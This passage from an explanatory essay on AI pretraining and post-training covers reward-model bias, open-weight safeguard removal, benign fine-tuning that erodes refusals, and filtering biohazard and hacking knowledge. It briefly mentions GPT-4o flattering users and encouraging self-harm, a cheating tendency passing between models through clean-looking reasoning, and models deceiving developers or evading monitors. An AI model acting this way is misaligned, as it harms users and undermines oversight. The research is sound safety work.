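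If elasticity is real, it is a reason to prefer a good default, because a model that reverts toward its earlier behavior is safer if that behavior was good. Maini and colleagues' results fit this, since their models with safer pretraining text stayed safer after fine-tuning on mathematics. Tice and colleagues' results fit less well, because their models trained on good documents resisted training on bad advice no better than the others. Any tendency to return to good behavior was too weak to help when the new data encouraged bad behavior.

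### Reward models start with a default too

Post-training often uses a reward model to score replies in place of a human judge. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a language model on people's choices between pairs of replies, so the reward model could keep preferences from the original model that those people never expressed.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for traces of pretraining in ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while models built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". In one pair of reward models,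 which the same developer trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

The base versions of a small Gemma and a small Llama already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words. To see how long the difference lasts, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions, with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then leveled off without closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team, trained by a different method on more than 630,000 pairs, still showed a striking gap.

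Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as described earlier, reweights the starting model's replies by the exponential of r/β. A base model's bias can therefore enter twice, through the starting model and through the reward r. Suppose a model is twice as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and a reward model built on it scores "love" 0.5 higher because of the same bias. With β at 0.5, training to the optimum would raise the ratio from 2 to about 5.4. A reward model from another family might cancel some of the bias or add one of its own.

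A preference for love over freedom is hardly dangerous, and one-word answers reveal little about conduct. Christian and colleagues didn't train assistants with these reward models, so the effect on a finished assistant remains an inference. The finding still matters for the choice of objective, because a developer who accepts a poor default and counts on correcting it later may be using a reward model built from the same base model.

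### Skills, alignment and unwelcome changes

Most of this evidence concerns skills.

| Study | Skills tested | Alignment tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Quality of answers | 30 sensitive prompts |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Mathematics, translation, instruction following | None |
| Springer and colleagues | Instruction following, reasoning, knowledge | None |
| Rofin and colleagues | General ability | None |
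| Yano and colleagues | Instruction following, knowledge | One test of truthfulness |
| Han and colleagues | Eleven tasks | One task |
| Baek and colleagues | Music, proofs, chemistry | None |
| Ji and colleagues | General instructions, in one experiment | Safe answers, truthfulness, positive sentiment |
| Christian and colleagues | None | Values in one-word answers |

The safety task in Han and colleagues' study is the only direct evidence here that a general pretraining setting makes alignment easier. They mixed 300 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions, then scored the models' answers to 100 harmful prompts. They report that higher weight decay in pretraining helped on this task, as it did on the study's other tasks. This evidence is limited to one task and to models of at most four billion parameters.

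The rest may not carry over to alignment. Fine-tuning for a skill succeeds if the model can do something new, whereas alignment mostly requires a model to choose reliably among things it can already do, including in situations the training data left out. A setting that helps a model learn mathematics may not make those choices more reliable. The better evidence that pretraining can make alignment easier comes from data that prepares the model for a particular target. Specification documents reduced the number of demonstrations needed, and models trained on toxic text showed gains under DPO.

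General plasticity doesn't favor good behavior over bad. If a setting halves the number of examples a model needs to learn any new behavior, it also halves the number needed to learn a bad one, whether from careless data or hostile fine-tuning. A developer who keeps the weights private can accept this, because nobody else can fine-tune the model without permission. If the weights are published, the setting makes fine-tuning easier for every later user, including hostile ones. Ji and colleagues found a hint of this danger for pretraining length: checkpoints with more pretraining lost their safe behavior faster at first when trained on unsafe answers. The researchers who studied learning rates and weight decay didn't compare how readily their models learned harmful behavior, although they already had the models needed to do so.

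## Who does the steering, and what happens when it fails

How much steerability a developer should want depends on who will have access to the model, and hostile fine-tuning of published weights is only one case to consider.

### Four parties

| Party | What it can change | Effect of greater steerability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Training data, weights, prompts and the surrounding software | Usually helps, because mistakes are cheaper to correct |
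| A business or user with legitimate aims | Prompts, and sometimes fine-tuning data | Helps, within the developer's limits |
| An attacker at the prompt | Only the text that the model reads | Harms if prompts do the steering, but much less if a protected channel does |
| Anyone who can change released weights | Everything, in their own copy | Helps honest users and attackers alike |

The last row differs from the others because the developer can't withdraw a model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Users of an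 open-weight model can also switch off any filter that comes with it, and nobody can monitor what they do. Casper and colleagues suggest widening access in stages, so that a developer finds more faults while it can still fix them.

Most people who download a model won't try to remove its safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, and the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But one person who removes the safeguards can share the modified model with many others. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original repositories of "uncensored" models and 8,164 redistributions of them. Those figures don't show how many people use the models or for what.

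### The case for keeping behavior changeable

Developers expect to change their minds about how a model should behave. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI writes its model spec for zero to three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects Claude's constitution to change in important ways. Developers can make such changes quickly with a new prompt or fine-tuning run, but replacing what a model learned in pretraining may take another pretraining run. Training one model with 6.9 billion parameters for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took about five days on 128 GPUs, and Reflection trained the much larger Beam on over 40 times as much text. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer may discover mistakes in pretraining data only at the end of a long run.

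Forethought's main argument is that behavior chosen for today's models may persist in much more capable ones. The essay describes four ways this could happen:

- Later models train on the output of earlier ones, and on what people write about them.
- Companies build internal agreement and training pipelines around a specification, and have tested it in billions of conversations, so they prefer small revisions.
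- Users and software come to rely on familiar behavior. OpenAI had trouble retiring GPT-4o for this reason.
- The public comes to expect certain behavior and objects when it changes.

The first of these can happen without anyone deciding on it. In one experiment that Forethought describes, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat, then kept only the written reasoning from attempts where it did not cheat. A second model, trained on that reasoning without the instruction, still picked up the tendency to cheat. So a flaw in one model's behavior could enter the next base model through text that looks clean.

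If behavior persists like this, a developer who commits to the wrong default may also be committing later models to it. Forethought doesn't measure the strength of the effect, but expects developers to overcome it fairly easily when the behavior is narrow and easy to notice. Abstract attitudes and goals could be harder to change.

The argument also supports good defaults, because they would persist too. Forethought would like developers to build in behavior that would be good in almost any future, such as deep honesty and a lack of loyalty to small groups, but it finds few such traits. It doubts that even corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, qualifies without limits, because absolute obedience would be dangerous if power became concentrated among a few people. For traits that may need to change, it recommends writing alternative specifications, training data and tests in advance.

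It is also not always good for a developer to be able to change a model easily, because resistance to change can be a protection. If the public knows that models are impartial about politicians and the companies that made them, a government or company that wants a loyal model will find it harder to get one quietly.

### Uses that need something other than an assistant

Some legitimate users don't want a model to behave like an assistant. A psychologist might want one that makes the mistakes people make, for example to try out an experiment before recruiting volunteers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models match human behavior using Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioral experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. They gave each model an experiment's transcript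 and measured how much probability it assigned to each participant's actual responses.

Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families were nearly always worse at predicting people than the base models they came from. The average effect, in standard deviations, was 0.11 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but the gap is growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models it was 0.02 in the second generation, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

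One possible reason for the gap is that post-trained models spread their probability over fewer answers, but Binz and colleagues ruled this out as the only cause after further analysis. The gap was widest on language and reasoning tasks. A base model may pick up people's reasoning shortcuts and biases from text, and reasoning training then replaces them with correct answers.

Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompts did little to improve the models' predictions, changing them by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. But fine-tuning did improve them. Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on part of an earlier version of the collection, predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its starting model on tasks outside its training data. So post-training can move a model away from human behavior, but also toward it when that is the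 goal.

Binz and colleagues did not compare base models pretrained on different text, so their results don't show that training a base model for good default behavior makes it less human-like. The steady improvement of the Qwen base models is mildly reassuring, since developers have been adding assistant-style text to pretraining. Still, a developer who moves most of post-training into pretraining could leave these researchers without the kind of model they need.

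### When the intervention is missing

People who download a base model get it without post-training, so they have only its default behavior unless they add their own safeguards. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports compliance rates of 0.75 and 0.88 for two Llama base models on its safety check.

An intervention can also weaken when a business adapts the model for legitimate work. Fine-tuning on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal can make an assistant stop refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes this failure to damage near the model's output, in the mechanism that turns a harmful request into a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that take speech as input also refused less after harmless fine-tuning, though they could still detect harm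 internally.

The audio result counts against the view that a clear concept of bad behavior makes a model safe, because the models kept the concept and still behaved worse. A clear concept makes a model easier to correct only if somebody notices that it needs correcting. Minder and colleagues restored most of their models' resistance by mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, but a business has to know to do that.

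A protected channel also does little to stop someone who has the model's weights. Behavior tied to a marked context can appear under ordinary prompts. If elasticity is real, it pulls a retrained model back toward what it learned in pretraining.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

People who hold the weights can undo an intervention, so a developer might prefer that the model never learn certain things. *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of this idea, concerns biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. For safety, O'Brien and colleagues used proxy knowledge, meaning facts from related research that are not dangerous in themselves.

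They began with about 24,000 scientific papers containing such knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers, and 6,178 remained after further checks. The researchers then searched about 410 million pretraining documents and removed every one containing two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents, many of them harmless. The same rule removed 9.36% of documents in midtraining, and they also tried having a small classifier review the flagged documents, which lowered that to 4.96%. Even with a classifier at both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

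Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested them on a public set of four-option questions, after removing those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested each answer without showing the model the alternatives. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

| Pretraining text | Four options shown | Answers scored separately | General ability |
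|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword filter, with classifier review in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the questions listed no answer choices. With choices listed, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance, though some of what they kept may come from general skill at multiple-choice tests.

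The filtered models' ignorance also lasted. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the relevant papers, over 10,000 steps, and their scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards the researchers added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Those safeguards also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this tenfold difference and describes selecting training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep modified models benign.

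*Deep Ignorance*, an article about the same experiments by EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab that co-led them, claims resistance rather than robustness, because enough good data would eventually teach the model what the filter had kept out. The researchers say 300 million tokens is not very much. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting suitable text, since the question set and paper collection used here cost their creators over $200,000 to make.

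Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. On 1,000 further questions, each with a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. One of the safeguards added after pretraining did block this, so the two protections complement each other. But no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

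A company that runs its own model can turn this weakness into a form of steering. EleutherAI suggests that the company could give only vetted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. The base model would be safe by default, and the company could restore the ability for one conversation at a time. If the weights are open, however, anyone can supply the documents.

In 2025 the researchers played down that danger, arguing that a person with a search tool could read the documents without a model's help. The lead author has since changed his mind. O'Brien (2026) writes that the argument was based too much on the chatbots of the time, and that AI agents now help him enormously even with programming, which he already knows how to do. He worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture", and thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

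Readers of his earlier posts also objected that a capable enough model could work out the missing facts from general chemistry and biology. Nobody can settle this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which scored well below open models of similar size even without a filter. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, though developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to say why.

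### Knowledge and conduct

These results seem to contradict those with toxic text, where keeping bad material made later correction easier. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering protects against harm that requires precise knowledge, and that keeping bad data helps only with propensities, such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge.

The difference is easier to see if harm is split into two factors:

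P(harm) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries)

Suppose an assistant complies with 5% of requests for dangerous instructions and would get 60% of them right. The risk per request is 3%, but it rises to 60% if somebody removes the assistant's refusals. If filtering the training data cut its success rate to 10%, the risk would be 0.5% with refusals and 10% without them. This invented example shows why a model's ignorance matters most when an attacker has its weights. Insults are different because they consist of ordinary words, so any fluent model can almost always produce one. Developers can only reduce how often it complies, and a model may need to recognize an insult to avoid it.

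O'Brien and colleagues tested their proposal on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on ordinary text and one on text without toxic and harmful pages. As they predicted, the filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts full of bad examples. But they tested only one pair of small models, and they based their hypothesis partly on earlier results from the same models. Predicting a new kind of behavior would be a stronger test.

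One worry about ignorance is that a model can't refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined this worry using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, removing words and phrases was far more effective. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the resulting model with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering.

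They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical words learned this better than the unfiltered model, refusing twice as many medical questions and hardly any more of the others. Rathi and Radford think this is because it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Filtering out toxic text doesn't make the task easier in this way, because clean text still contains the words and lacks only the ways people use them to hurt each other. This fits the distinction between knowledge and conduct, and explains why the same kind of filter can make a model easier to control in one case and harder in the other.

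The result has limits that matter for *Deep Ignorance*, which also removed whole documents. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer who wanted to allow questions about neurology but not infectious disease would find such a model harder to steer.

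The distinction between knowledge and conduct explains most of the conflict, but not all of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for entire scientific domains but not for some niche topics, though both are knowledge. Tice and colleagues' base model behaved better on their questions when they removed most text about AI, so filtering can sometimes improve conduct too. And since rewritten or labelled pages can also teach a model to recognize bad conduct, the distinction doesn't justify keeping raw 4chan text.

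### Hacking, persuasion and deception

Some abilities combine knowledge and conduct with ordinary skills, most clearly hacking, which draws on the same understanding of software as programming and defending a system. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before the planned release of its weights. Moonshot removed security-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, and tried to leave general programming ability intact.

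These measures had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81%, and a version without them scored 90.5%, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. The model still did better than the previous Kimi model. Moonshot says it doesn't want to publish weights that extend the absolute limit of what such models can do. OpenAI applied a similar standard to gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives extra weight to how much harm the model would add to what existing models already allow, because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

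By that standard, a partial reduction can be worthwhile, but only until the next model. A general improvement in programming may add more hacking ability than the filter removed, since the model can work out what it never read. O'Brien calls Moonshot's results weak and worries that the public will hear only that the company filtered its data.

Persuasion is closer to conduct. Rathi and Radford want models to help people write good prose but not run disinformation campaigns, and models learn both skills from much the same text. A charity appeal and a scam both rely on a sympathetic story, a sense of urgency and a clear request. Removing every example of these techniques from the training data would make the model a bad writer. The appeal and the scam differ in whether their claims are true and whom they serve, so a model that has learned to recognize manipulation is probably easier to keep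 honest than one that has never seen it, though no experiment discussed here has tested this.

Filtering might remove some of the knowledge a model could use to deceive its developers. Models can learn how people lie from the many novels in their training data, but information about how developers test and monitor them would also help. That information is specific and comes from a fairly small body of writing, so it is more like virology than rudeness. O'Brien has proposed filtering it out, and is concerned that future models will otherwise train on detailed post-mortems of AI incidents. Tice and colleagues' filter removed most such text along with everything else about AI, but their two-choice questions measured what the model preferred to do, not whether it could get past a monitor.
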